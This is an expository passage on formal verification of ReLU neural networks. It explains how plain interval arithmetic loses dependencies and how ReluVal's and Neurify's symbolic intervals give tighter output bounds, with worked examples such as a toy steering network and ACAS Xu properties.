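# Symbolic interval propagation in ReluVal and Neurify

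## What has to be proved about a ReLU network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof instead of testing to show that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in some set. Five researchers at Columbia University wrote two programs for this purpose and published both in 2018. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes ReluVal, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) describes its successor, Neurify. Both programs compute limits on a network's output over an allowed range of inputs by carrying linear formulas in the inputs from layer to layer. Verification is still an active field with its own contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest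 round, in which the organisers ran all the tools themselves, with standard file formats for the networks and for the properties to prove.

### Networks of weighted sums and ReLUs

A feedforward neural network turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. To compute that number, the network multiplies every value in the preceding layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. In the networks considered here, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

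Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, collect the weights of layer i in a matrix Wᵢ and its biases in a vector bᵢ. With z₀ = x for the input, layer i computes

ẑᵢ = Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(ẑᵢ)

where ReLU acts on each entry separately. The hat marks the values before the ReLU. In ReluVal's treatment the last layer has no ReLU, so the output y = f(x) is a plain weighted sum and may be negative. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. Training has already fixed the weights and biases by the time verification begins.

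The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1) has one input and two hidden neurons, so it is small enough to follow by hand. Its hidden weights are both 1, its hidden biases are 0 and 1, and its output weights are 1 and −1. Let x range over [−1, 3]. For x below 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and f(x) = −(x+1), which falls from 0 towards −1 as x increases. For x at or above 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so f(x) = x − (x+1) = −1. The true output range is therefore [−1, 0].

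### The verification question

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The question is whether

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

In ReluVal, the set X is a box, meaning that each input variable has a lower and an upper limit and X contains every combination of values within those limits. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and the property holds exactly when no counterexample exists. Many programs search for a counterexample until they find one or can show that there is none.

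The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tells the aircraft (the "ownship") whether to turn away from an intruder. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the system's developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concern about the memory of certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with an array of 45 neural networks, which takes less than 3 MB. Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until vertical separation is lost (nine values), select one of the 45 networks. The other five are that network's inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, hence 300 ReLUs,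 and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

One of the properties that Katz and colleagues wrote down, φ₅, concerns an intruder that is close and coming from the left. Its input box is:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to intruder (feet) | 250 | 400 |
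| Angle to intruder (radians) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Intruder's heading relative to ownship (radians) | −3.141592 | −3.136592 |
| Speed of ownship (feet per second) | 100 | 400 |
| Speed of intruder (feet per second) | 0 | 400 |

The output condition is that "strong right" has the lowest of the five scores, at every point of the box.

Image classifiers have a different kind of property to prove. Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 512 neurons and ten outputs, one per digit. The network chooses the digit with the highest output. Suppose it correctly reads an image x₀ as a 7. The images made by raising or lowering each pixel of x₀ by at most ε form a 784-dimensional box, and the condition to prove is that y₇ > yⱼ for every other digit j throughout that box. This property is called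 local robustness. If it fails, there is an adversarial example, an image almost identical to x₀ that the network misreads.

A proof of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one image, such as a handwritten 7, and does not show that the network classifies 7s correctly in general. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) explains that nobody can write down what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common styles of handwriting, so there is no full specification to check the network against. Verification therefore has to use particular sets of inputs for which the right answer is clear.

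Both example properties compare several outputs, but each can be expressed with a single number. For the digit 7, that number is the largest of the nine differences yⱼ − y₇, which must stay below zero. Liu and colleagues point out that extra layers in the network can compute this maximum, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A method that can bound one output of a ReLU network can therefore handle comparisons too.

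### Why testing and enumeration fall short

Testing can refute a property with a single failure but can never prove one, because the box contains infinitely many points and the network may misbehave between any two tested points. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues judge insufficient for a continuous network. Rounding the inputs to a finite grid still leaves too many images to test. If pixels take only whole-number values and each may change by at most 1, there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

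A verifier can exploit the structure of ReLU networks. Each ReLU is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. Once the on/off state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. What remains is a linear program, in which a linear expression is optimised under linear inequalities, and efficient software for solving these has long existed. The calculation above for f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1) used this approach. It handled the pattern "off, on" for negative x and the pattern "on, on" for the rest, then combined the two answers to get the exact range.

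Each additional ReLU can double the number of activation patterns, so a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or roughly 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these never occur for any input in the box, but finding out which ones do is part of the verification work.

Nor is there much hope of a shortcut that works for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input satisfies given linear conditions on a ReLU network's inputs and outputs. Their proof turns a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each naming three statements of which at least one must be true, and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all the clauses together. Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃, the expression

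1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can compute this for every clause and add up the results, and the formula has a solution exactly when the sum can reach the number of clauses. (A further ReLU construction keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that was fast on all networks would thus be fast on all 3-SAT formulas, and no known algorithm is. The theorem is about the worst case, however, and leaves room for methods that do well on the networks people actually train.

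Many ReLUs never switch between on and off within a given box. Suppose a program has computed numbers l and u such that a ReLU's input ẑ satisfies l ≤ ẑ ≤ u everywhere in the box. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is on throughout and its output equals its input. If u ≤ 0, it is off throughout and its output is zero. In either case the ReLU is stable, and the program can replace it with a linear function without any error. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable. In the two-neuron example, x + 1 stays within [0, 4], so the ReLU that receives it is stable, while the ReLU that receives x is unstable because x ranges over [−1, 3].

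Whether a ReLU is unstable in this sense depends on the computed bounds as well as on the network. A ReLU whose input truly stays between 0.5 and 4 is always on, but a program that has only established the bounds −1 and 6 must treat it as unstable. Since k unstable ReLUs leave at most 2ᵏ patterns, sharper bounds shrink the problem. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that once they had fixed the states of about 10% of the ReLUs by case distinction, the tightened bounds determined the states of all the others. In the Neurify paper, Wang and colleagues call unstable ReLUs "overestimated nodes" and observe that in most networks they are only a small proportion of the total.

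### Proof by an enclosing range

Bounds can also prove a property without examining any on/off pattern. Suppose a program computes an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on the box. If every value in the interval meets the condition, then so does every output, and the property is proved, even if the interval is wider than the true range of outputs.

The computed output range has to be tight enough to prove the property. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a toy steering network whose inputs are the distance to an intruder, between 4 and 6, and the intruder's angle of approach, between 1 and 5. The property is that the steering angle never exceeds 20. A crude calculation encloses the output in [0, 22], and a more careful one in [6, 16]. The narrower range proves the property. The wider one leaves it undecided, because the values between 20 and 22 may be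 a product of the crude calculation, as they are here. A program left with such a range has to tighten it, find an input that violates the property, or stop without an answer.

An output range that is too wide can keep the program from proving a true property, whereas one that is too narrow could lead it to certify a network that fails. Methods of this kind therefore round every doubtful step outwards. They aim to be sound, meaning that any property they report as proved does hold. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. A method is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct answer, either a proof or a genuine counterexample. A single pass that encloses the output range is sound but not complete, and to settle more cases a program has to add some form of search.

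### Solver-based checking before 2018

When the Columbia group began publishing on guarantees for neural networks, the usual way to get them was to use a SAT or SMT solver. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula, and an SMT solver also handles formulas that contain constraints such as linear inequalities. A ReLU network translates easily into such a formula, with one true/false choice per ReLU, but general-purpose solvers then had to work through many combinations of choices. Ehlers cites earlier studies on networks with other activation functions, of which one reached 6 nodes and another found 26 already challenging.

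Two programs from 2017 did much better because their designers built them around the ReLU. In Ehlers's program, which later authors call Planet, a SAT solver chooses on/off states one after another. Before each new choice, a linear-programming solver checks whether the states chosen so far can still lead to a counterexample. It represents each ReLU whose state is still undecided by a triangle of linear constraints. If no counterexample is possible, the SAT solver records the conflict and never again tries a combination that contains it. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method for linear programs. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that violate the ReLU function. The algorithm repairs these violations as it runs, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU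 five times. Reluplex is sound and complete as a mathematical procedure, but it ran out of time on some ACAS Xu properties.

ReluVal, which Wang and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2018, does not use a solver. It computes enclosing ranges and, where a range is too loose, splits the input box into smaller boxes and tries again. It can check the smaller boxes independently and therefore in parallel, which is hard to do with an SMT solver. ReluVal was much faster than Reluplex on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but splitting the box works far less well with 784 inputs. The same five authors addressed that weakness in Neurify, which they presented at NeurIPS later that year. Neurify computes tighter ranges and uses a linear-programming solver to refine the result at selected unstable ReLUs.

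## Plain interval arithmetic and the dependencies it loses

The interval [0, 22] for the toy steering network's output came from plain interval arithmetic. This method stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and computes each layer's limits from those of the previous layer. It does not record how the limits depend on the inputs.

Ramon Moore developed interval analysis to keep track of errors in computer calculations. Netlib lists a report on automatic error analysis that he wrote at Lockheed in 1959. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) cites his 1966 work for the traditional method. The same rules of interval arithmetic apply when the uncertainty comes from an input box instead of rounding. Researchers who train neural networks call the method interval bound propagation.

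### Rules for weighted sums and ReLUs

Suppose a neuron multiplies the values z₁, …, zₙ of the preceding layer by weights w₁, …, wₙ and adds a bias b. Suppose also that each zⱼ lies between lⱼ and uⱼ. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the lower end of its interval and largest at the upper end, and a negative weight reverses the two. The limits on the weighted sum are therefore

lower limit = b + Σ wⱼlⱼ (over positive weights) + Σ wⱼuⱼ (over negative weights)

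upper limit = b + Σ wⱼuⱼ (over positive weights) + Σ wⱼlⱼ (over negative weights)

Subtraction is a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. The lower end of the result is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the upper end of the result is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. For example, [2, 3] − [0, 1] = [2 − 1, 3 − 0] = [1, 3].

The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends:

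ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

This turns [−1, 3] into [0, 3], and [−4, −2] into [0, 0].

A property called inclusion isotonicity guarantees that the result contains every output the network can produce. An interval calculation F is inclusion isotonic if smaller input intervals always give a result inside the earlier one:

Y ⊆ X implies F(Y) ⊆ F(X).

Both rules have this property because raising a lower limit or reducing an upper limit among the inputs never loosens the limits the formulas produce. A chain of such steps also has the property, and so does the whole network. Any point x in the input box X can be treated as an interval of zero width, [x, x]. On such an interval the rules reduce to ordinary arithmetic, so F([x, x]) = f(x). Since [x, x] lies inside X, f(x) lies inside F(X) by isotonicity. Wang and colleagues give this proof for ReluVal, with definitions from the textbook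 *Introduction to interval analysis* by Moore, Kearfott and Cloud (2009). Isotonicity also means that a smaller box inside X never produces a wider output range, which is useful when a program cuts the box into pieces.

### The dependency problem

Each rule is exact on its own. If the values zⱼ can vary independently, the weighted sum reaches both of its computed limits, and so does a ReLU whose input covers all of [l, u]. The bounds become loose when a calculation combines intervals that depend on the same input.

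Wang and colleagues show this with a network that feeds x to two neurons, which compute 2x and −x, and then adds the results. The output is 2x − x = x, so for x in [0, 1] the true range is [0, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic first encloses 2x in [0, 2] and x in [0, 1], and then subtracts:

[0, 2] − [0, 1] = [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]

The computed range is three times as wide as the true one. An output of −1 would require x = 0 in the first neuron and x = 1 in the second, and an output of 2 would require the reverse. This overestimation is called the dependency problem. It occurs even for x − x, which is always 0 but comes out as [−1, 1] on the same inputs, because the subtraction rule treats the two copies of x as if they could take different values.

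Interval arithmetic gives the exact range of a continuous formula in which each variable appears only once. Rewriting 2x − x as x, for example, removes the error completely. A fully connected neural network uses each variable many times, because every neuron receives every value from the layer before. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so any one input can affect any one output along 50⁶ different paths, or about 16 billion.

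### The steering network

The toy steering network takes a distance x in [4, 6] and an angle y in [1, 5]. Its two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, then apply a ReLU to each result. The output is the first hidden value minus the second.

The hidden ranges are

2x + 3y: [2·4 + 3·1, 2·6 + 3·5] = [11, 27]

x + y: [4 + 1, 6 + 5] = [5, 11]

Both intervals are exact. Both are also positive, so the two ReLUs are on throughout the box and change nothing. The last step gives

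[11, 27] − [5, 11] = [11 − 11, 27 − 5] = [0, 22]

On this box, however, the network computes (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y. Its smallest value is 4 + 2·1 = 6 and its largest is 6 + 2·5 = 16, so the true range is [6, 16].

An output of 22 would require the first hidden neuron to reach 27 while the second stays at 5. But the second is 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1, and the first reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, where the second is 11 and the output is 16. The lower limit of 0 is also unreachable, because it would require the first neuron to be at its minimum while the second is at its maximum.

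The steering angle stays at least 4 below its limit of 20, but a program that has only the intervals [11, 27] and [5, 11] cannot prove that the angle stays within the limit, because a different network with the same hidden ranges might produce an output of 21. The formulas 2x + 3y and x + y would be enough to prove it, but plain interval arithmetic discarded them after computing their bounds.

### The one-input example and the bend of the ReLU

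In the steering network every ReLU is stable. The one-input example f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1), on x in [−1, 3], adds an unstable one. The calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Plain intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x | [−1, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| x + 1 | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| ReLU(x) | [0, 3] | [0, 3] |
| ReLU(x+1) | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(x+1) | [−4, 3] | [−1, 0] |

All the intervals are exact until the last line, where the computed range is seven times as wide as the true one. The lower bound of −4 combines ReLU(x) = 0, which requires x ≤ 0, with ReLU(x+1) = 4, which requires x = 3. The upper bound of 3 combines x = 3 in the first neuron with x = −1 in the second.

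The two hidden values are the coordinates of a point in the plane. As x increases from −1 to 3, the point moves from (0, 0) up to (0, 1) and then along a straight line to (3, 4). Plain interval arithmetic replaces this bent path with the rectangle from (0, 0) to (3, 4). The rectangle's extreme outputs occur at the corners (0, 4) and (3, 0), neither of which is near the path.

In their account of symbolic intervals, Kern and colleagues distinguish two things that make the range of a ReLU network hard to compute: the loss of dependencies on shared inputs and the bend in the ReLU.

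Removing the ReLUs from the one-input example separates the two effects. The network then computes x − (x + 1), which equals −1 for every x. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−1, 3] − [0, 4] = [−5, 3], an interval of width 8 around a constant. Lost dependencies can therefore greatly widen the output interval even in a purely linear network. The remedy there is simple, since a program can multiply out the layers, collect the terms in each input and compute limits only at the end.

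This remedy is not exact in general, because ReLU bends at 0. On [−1, 3], ReLU(x) is 0 at both x = −1 and x = 0 but 3 at x = 3, and no single linear expression in x takes all three values. A method that records dependencies as linear expressions therefore introduces some error at an unstable ReLU. Plain interval arithmetic adds no error at the neuron itself, because [0, 3] is the exact range of ReLU(x), but the interval does not record which x produced which value. ReluVal and Neurify handle the bend differently.

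### How the error grows with depth

Each layer of a network combines the outputs of the previous layer, so an interval that is already too wide goes into another calculation that ignores dependencies. An example is a small linear network in which every layer turns a pair of numbers (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and both inputs range over [−1, 1].

After one layer, both values have the exact range [−2, 2]. A second layer computes

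(a + b) + (a − b) = 2a

(a + b) − (a − b) = 2b

so the true ranges are still [−2, 2]. Plain interval arithmetic adds and subtracts two intervals [−2, 2] and gets [−4, 4]. The true range doubles once every two layers, while the computed range doubles at every layer. After ten layers the truth is [−32, 32] and the computed interval is [−1024, 1024].

The cause is again that the box has corners no permitted input can reach. After the first layer, the box contains the point (2, 2), but reaching it would require a = 2 and b = 0, which is not a permitted input. Each layer reshapes the set of reachable points, and plain interval arithmetic then encloses the result in a new axis-aligned box. This is known as the wrapping effect in the literature on differential equations.

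Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analyse this growth for linear networks whose layers are random orthogonal maps (rotations and reflections, which preserve distances). For large n, each layer of n neurons multiplies the width of the plain intervals by about √(2n/π). The smallest box around the true outputs grows by that factor only once, however many layers there are. With n = 50, the factor is about 5.6, so six layers would widen the computed intervals about 32,000-fold, while the true ranges would be only about 5.6 times as wide as the inputs. Trained networks do not consist of random rotations, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict the error on a network such as ACAS Xu.

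A formula from Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, applies to any linear network and shows where the information disappears. They describe an interval by its centre and its radius, which is half its width. Let ε be the vector of input radii, let W₁, …, W_L be the weight matrices, and let |W| stand for the matrix W with every minus sign removed. The output radii are

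true: |W_L ⋯ W₁| ε

plain intervals: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁| ε

The first expression multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions can cancel, whereas the second takes absolute values at each layer, which prevents this cancellation. Both intervals have the same centre.

The steering network behaves as a linear network on its box, so the formula applies. The box is centred at x = 5 and y = 3, where the output is 11, and its radii are 1 and 2. The hidden weights are (2, 3) and (1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and −1. Multiplying the weights of the two layers before taking absolute values gives combined weights of 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the output radius is 1·1 + 2·2 = 5 and the range is [6, 16]. Taking absolute values first gives 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4, so the radius is 3·1 + 4·2 = 11 and the range is [0, 22].

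Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the true radius to the plain one the tightness, which is 5/11 here. It equals 1 when there is nothing to cancel. A two-layer linear network has tightness 1 for every input box exactly when, for each input and each output, the contributions along all connecting paths have the same sign. Networks with random initial weights are far from meeting this condition. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, the expected true radius is about 0.056 of the expected plain radius, and the tightness falls exponentially as layers are added. ReLUs increase the tightness only slightly. With one wide hidden layer of ReLUs, it is about √2 times that of the linear network, the same as for a linear network of half the width.

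Training can reduce the looseness, but it also lowers accuracy. Mao and colleagues measured tightness on networks that classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They considered vanishingly small input boxes, within which no ReLU changes state, so the entire gap came from lost dependencies. A network trained on perturbed images, with each pixel value shifted by at most 2/255 of its full scale, had an accuracy of 81.2% and a tightness of 0.001, meaning the plain intervals were roughly a thousand times too wide. When training penalised wide plain intervals, the tightness rose to 0.803, but the accuracy dropped to 63.0%. Plain interval arithmetic can therefore work well on networks trained to suit it. ReluVal was designed to verify existing networks, so it needed a better way to compute the bounds.

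### Affine arithmetic, an earlier remedy

Before anyone applied these ideas to neural networks, numerical analysts had already developed a method that keeps linear terms. Affine arithmetic, which Krukowski and colleagues take from a 2004 article by de Figueiredo and Stolfi, represents an uncertain quantity as

x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ

The coefficients are ordinary numbers, and each symbol ε stands for an unknown value between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same source of uncertainty share a symbol, and adding or subtracting the quantities adds or subtracts their coefficients for that symbol. A program computes an interval only at the end, with centre x₀ and radius |x₁| + … + |xₙ|.

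Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the gain from affine arithmetic with the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, where all three variables range over [−1, 1]. Plain interval arithmetic encloses the first in [−2, 4] and the second in [−3, 5], and so their sum in [−5, 9]. Affine arithmetic adds the coefficients first, so the x and y terms cancel. This leaves 2 + z and gives the exact range, [1, 3].

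Affine arithmetic is exact on linear layers. At an unstable ReLU, it replaces the function with a linear expression and adds a new symbol to cover the largest possible error. Each new symbol lengthens the expressions, so the amount of computation depends on how many ReLUs are unstable. ReluVal's symbolic intervals also carry linear terms forward, but they use only the network's input variables and keep separate expressions for the lower and upper bounds.

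Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared plain and affine arithmetic on six published networks. For inputs of width 0.02, a network with six layers of 500 neurons had an average output width of 35.15 under plain interval arithmetic and 0.19 under affine arithmetic. On a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the widths were 1,088.51 and 9.35. Affine arithmetic had a much smaller advantage for inputs of width 0.1, where the widths for the six-layer network were 315.58 and 131.77. Wider inputs make more ReLUs unstable, which would explain some of this change. But the researchers also tested another program that, by their description, encloses the ReLU in the same way, and its output width on that network was only 0.41. The affine width of 131.77 may therefore be due more to an implementation detail than to a limit of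 affine arithmetic.

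## Carrying linear expressions through the network

Plain interval arithmetic stores two numbers for each neuron. ReluVal stores two formulas, Eq_low and Eq_up, which are linear expressions in the network's inputs. If z(x) is the neuron's value at input x, then

Eq_low(x) ≤ z(x) ≤ Eq_up(x)

for every x in the input box. The pair is the neuron's symbolic interval. Its two ends change with x, so it encloses the neuron's value separately at each point of the box.

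### Two rows of coefficients

A linear expression in d inputs has the form a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c, which a program can store as a row of d + 1 numbers, (a₁, …, a_d, c). Liu and colleagues, whose survey includes a short reimplementation of ReluVal, treat c as the coefficient of an extra input that always equals 1. Each neuron has one row for Eq_low and one for Eq_up, so an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, needs twelve numbers per neuron. In every layer, the coefficients refer to the network's original inputs.

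A neuron in the first layer computes w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b before its ReLU. This is a linear expression in the inputs, so it is both the lower and upper bound, and the neuron's two rows are equal. In the steering network, both rows of the first hidden neuron are (2, 3, 0), for 2x + 3y, and both rows of the second are (1, 1, 0), for x + y. A neuron's two rows can differ only if an earlier ReLU is unstable.

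### The rule for weighted sums

Suppose a neuron in a later layer multiplies a value z by a weight w, and z lies between Eq_low and Eq_up. If w is positive, wz is at most w·Eq_up. If w is negative, multiplication reverses the inequalities, and wz is at most w·Eq_low. Adding these bounds for all incoming values gives an upper expression for the sum, and swapping Eq_low and Eq_up gives a lower one.

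For a whole layer with weight matrix W, let W₊ be W with every negative entry replaced by 0, and W₋ be W with every positive entry replaced by 0. Then

Eq_up′ = W₊ Eq_up + W₋ Eq_low + b

Eq_low′ = W₊ Eq_low + W₋ Eq_up + b

Here Eq_up and Eq_low stand for the stacked rows of the previous layer, and the bias b changes only the constants. The ReluVal paper omits the bias from the rule, but Liu and colleagues include it. The rule also covers convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at many positions in an image. Neurify multiplies the symbolic intervals by those weights in the same way.

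For example, let x range over [0, 10], and suppose earlier layers have established that

x ≤ z₁ ≤ x + 2

x − 1 ≤ z₂ ≤ x + 1

A neuron that computes z₁ − z₂ + 3 then has the expressions

Eq_up′ = (x + 2) − (x − 1) + 3 = 6

Eq_low′ = x − (x + 1) + 3 = 2

The x terms cancel, and the neuron's value lies in [2, 6]. Plain interval arithmetic uses only the ranges [0, 12] for z₁ and [−1, 11] for z₂, and gives [−8, 16].

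The gap between the two expressions does not cancel. Subtracting the second rule from the first gives

Eq_up′ − Eq_low′ = |W| (Eq_up − Eq_low)

where |W| is again W without its minus signs. Both z₁ and z₂ have a gap of 2, and the new neuron has a gap of 2 + 2 = 4, even though its formula subtracts one value from the other. Symbolic intervals therefore remove the looseness that comes from shared input terms, but any gap that has opened between a lower and an upper expression passes through later layers by the same absolute-value rule as the width of a plain interval. If the gap is zero, it stays zero through every weighted sum.

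When the two expressions are the same, the rule adds like terms. For the network that computes 2x − x, Wang and colleagues give the hidden neurons the symbolic intervals [2x, 2x] and [−x, −x], which add up to [x, x]. With x in [0, 1], the output range is [0, 1], whereas plain intervals gave [−1, 2]. In the linear network whose layers turn (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), the expressions are 2a and 2b after two layers and 32a and 32b after ten. The computed range is then the true range, [−32, 32], whereas plain intervals gave [−1024, 1024].

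An ACAS Xu network has roughly 16 billion paths between one input and one output. If every ReLU is stable, the coefficient of an input in the output's expression equals the sum, over every path whose ReLUs are all on, of the product of the path's weights. ReluVal never lists the paths, because each layer's matrix multiplication adds the contributions that arrive at the same neuron.

### From an expression to numbers

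A program needs numbers at two points: to test whether a ReLU is stable, and to compare an output with its limit. For an expression a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + c, with each xⱼ between a lower limit and an upper limit, the rule is:

- For the maximum, put in the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one.
- For the minimum, do the reverse.

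Over the steering network's box, where x is in [4, 6] and y is in [1, 5], the expression x − 2y has a maximum of 6 − 2·1 = 4 and a minimum of 4 − 2·5 = −6.

Liu and colleagues write the rule in terms of the box's centre m and its radii r. The concrete bounds are

a·m + c ± (|a₁|r₁ + … + |a_d|r_d)

The expression x − 2y equals −1 at the centre (5, 3), and the radii are 1 and 2, so its range is −1 ± (1·1 + 2·2), or [−6, 4] again.

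These bounds are exact for a single expression. Each variable appears in only one term, and the variables in a box vary independently, so all the terms can reach their largest values at once. The maximum therefore occurs at a corner of the box. A box with 784 inputs has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, but the signs of the coefficients determine which one gives the maximum, so no search is needed.

Plain interval arithmetic applies the same formula at every layer, using the preceding layer's neurons in place of the inputs. ReluVal is more precise because it applies the formula only to the network's inputs, which, unlike hidden neurons, can vary independently.

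If an input set has slanted sides, the rule may pick a corner outside the set. If the steering network's inputs also had to satisfy x + y ≤ 8, this constraint would exclude the corner (6, 5) and lower the maximum of x + 2y from 16 to 12, at (4, 4). Liu and colleagues' version of Neurify accepts such sets and finds the concrete bounds by linear programming.

### ReLUs that stay on or off

Before passing a neuron through its ReLU, ReluVal computes the minimum of Eq_low and the maximum of Eq_up over the box. If the maximum of Eq_up is at most 0, the ReLU is off for every input in the box, and ReluVal sets both expressions to zero. If the minimum of Eq_low is at least 0, the ReLU is on for every input, and both expressions pass to the next layer unchanged.

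Neither case adds any error. In the one-input example, the row (1, 1) of the neuron that computes x + 1 passes through unchanged. The ReLU that receives x is unstable, so it needs a different rule.

Tighter bounds also make more ReLUs stable. Suppose the steering network had a second hidden layer, with a neuron that subtracts twice the second hidden value from the first. Plain interval arithmetic would compute

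[11, 27] − 2·[5, 11] = [11 − 22, 27 − 10] = [−11, 17]

and would have to treat the ReLU as unstable. With expressions, the neuron's input is

(2x + 3y) − 2(x + y) = y

which lies in [1, 5], so the ReLU is on throughout the box. The uncertainty about its state came entirely from the lost dependencies.

### The steering network solved

Both ReLUs in the steering network are on throughout the box, so the hidden neurons' expressions pass through to the output neuron, which has weights 1 and −1. Since each hidden neuron's lower and upper expressions are equal, the rule for weighted sums gives the same result for both bounds:

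Eq_up = Eq_low = (2x + 3y) − (x + y) = x + 2y

The stored rows are:

| Neuron | Coefficient of x | Coefficient of y | Constant | Concrete bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 2 | 3 | 0 | [11, 27] |
| Second hidden | 1 | 1 | 0 | [5, 11] |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | [6, 16] |

The output stays within [6, 16], which proves that the steering angle never exceeds 20. The hidden neurons have the same concrete bounds as under plain interval arithmetic, so the whole improvement comes from subtracting the expressions before putting in numbers.

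The expression also shows where the extreme values occur. If the limit on the steering angle were 15, the corner x = 6, y = 5 would be a counterexample, because the network's output there is 27 − 11 = 16. The expression x + 2y is therefore enough to prove or refute any limit on the angle on this box.

### When the computed range is exact

The steering network is an example of a general result, which Wang and colleagues prove in an appendix to the Neurify paper. If no ReLU in the earlier layers is unstable, a neuron's lower and upper expressions are the same and describe its input exactly everywhere in the box.

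The proof goes layer by layer. In the first layer, both expressions equal the neuron's weighted sum, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds for some layer, and every ReLU in that layer is stable. Each neuron there has one exact expression, and its ReLU either keeps that expression or replaces it with 0, whichever is correct on the whole box. Write Eq for the resulting expressions. Because W₊ + W₋ = W, the upper rule for the next layer gives

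W₊ Eq + W₋ Eq + b = W Eq + b

and the lower rule gives the same. This is exactly what the network computes, so the claim holds for the next layer too.

If the network has no unstable ReLU, the argument holds through the output layer, so the output expressions are exact. Wang and colleagues state this as a corollary. Evaluating a single linear expression over a box also gives its exact range, so the computed range of each output is its true range, apart from rounding error.

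As long as the program has met no unstable ReLU in earlier layers, its expressions are exact and so are its concrete bounds. So although an unstable ReLU is defined by computed bounds, the first layer in which the program reports one contains a ReLU whose input really does take both signs in the box. If no ReLU's input takes both signs anywhere in the network, ReluVal will therefore establish this in a single pass and return the exact range. Plain interval arithmetic doesn't guarantee this. For example, it computed the range [−11, 17] for the neuron whose true range is [1, 5].

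Even exact ranges for each output may not show which output is larger. Suppose a network has the outputs y₁ = x and y₂ = x + 1, with x in [0, 3]. Their exact ranges, [0, 3] and [1, 4], overlap, although y₂ is always larger. If a program converts each output to a numeric range before comparing them, it loses the information that both depend on the same x. Subtracting the expressions first gives y₂ − y₁ = 1, which shows that y₂ is larger. Since the output layer has no ReLU, this subtraction is another weighted sum. For a handwritten 7, a program can handle the nine differences yⱼ − y₇ in the same way.

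### Small boxes

The smaller the box, the fewer ReLUs can switch between active and inactive inside it. If no ReLU's input is exactly 0 at a given point, then no ReLU switches within a small enough box around that point.

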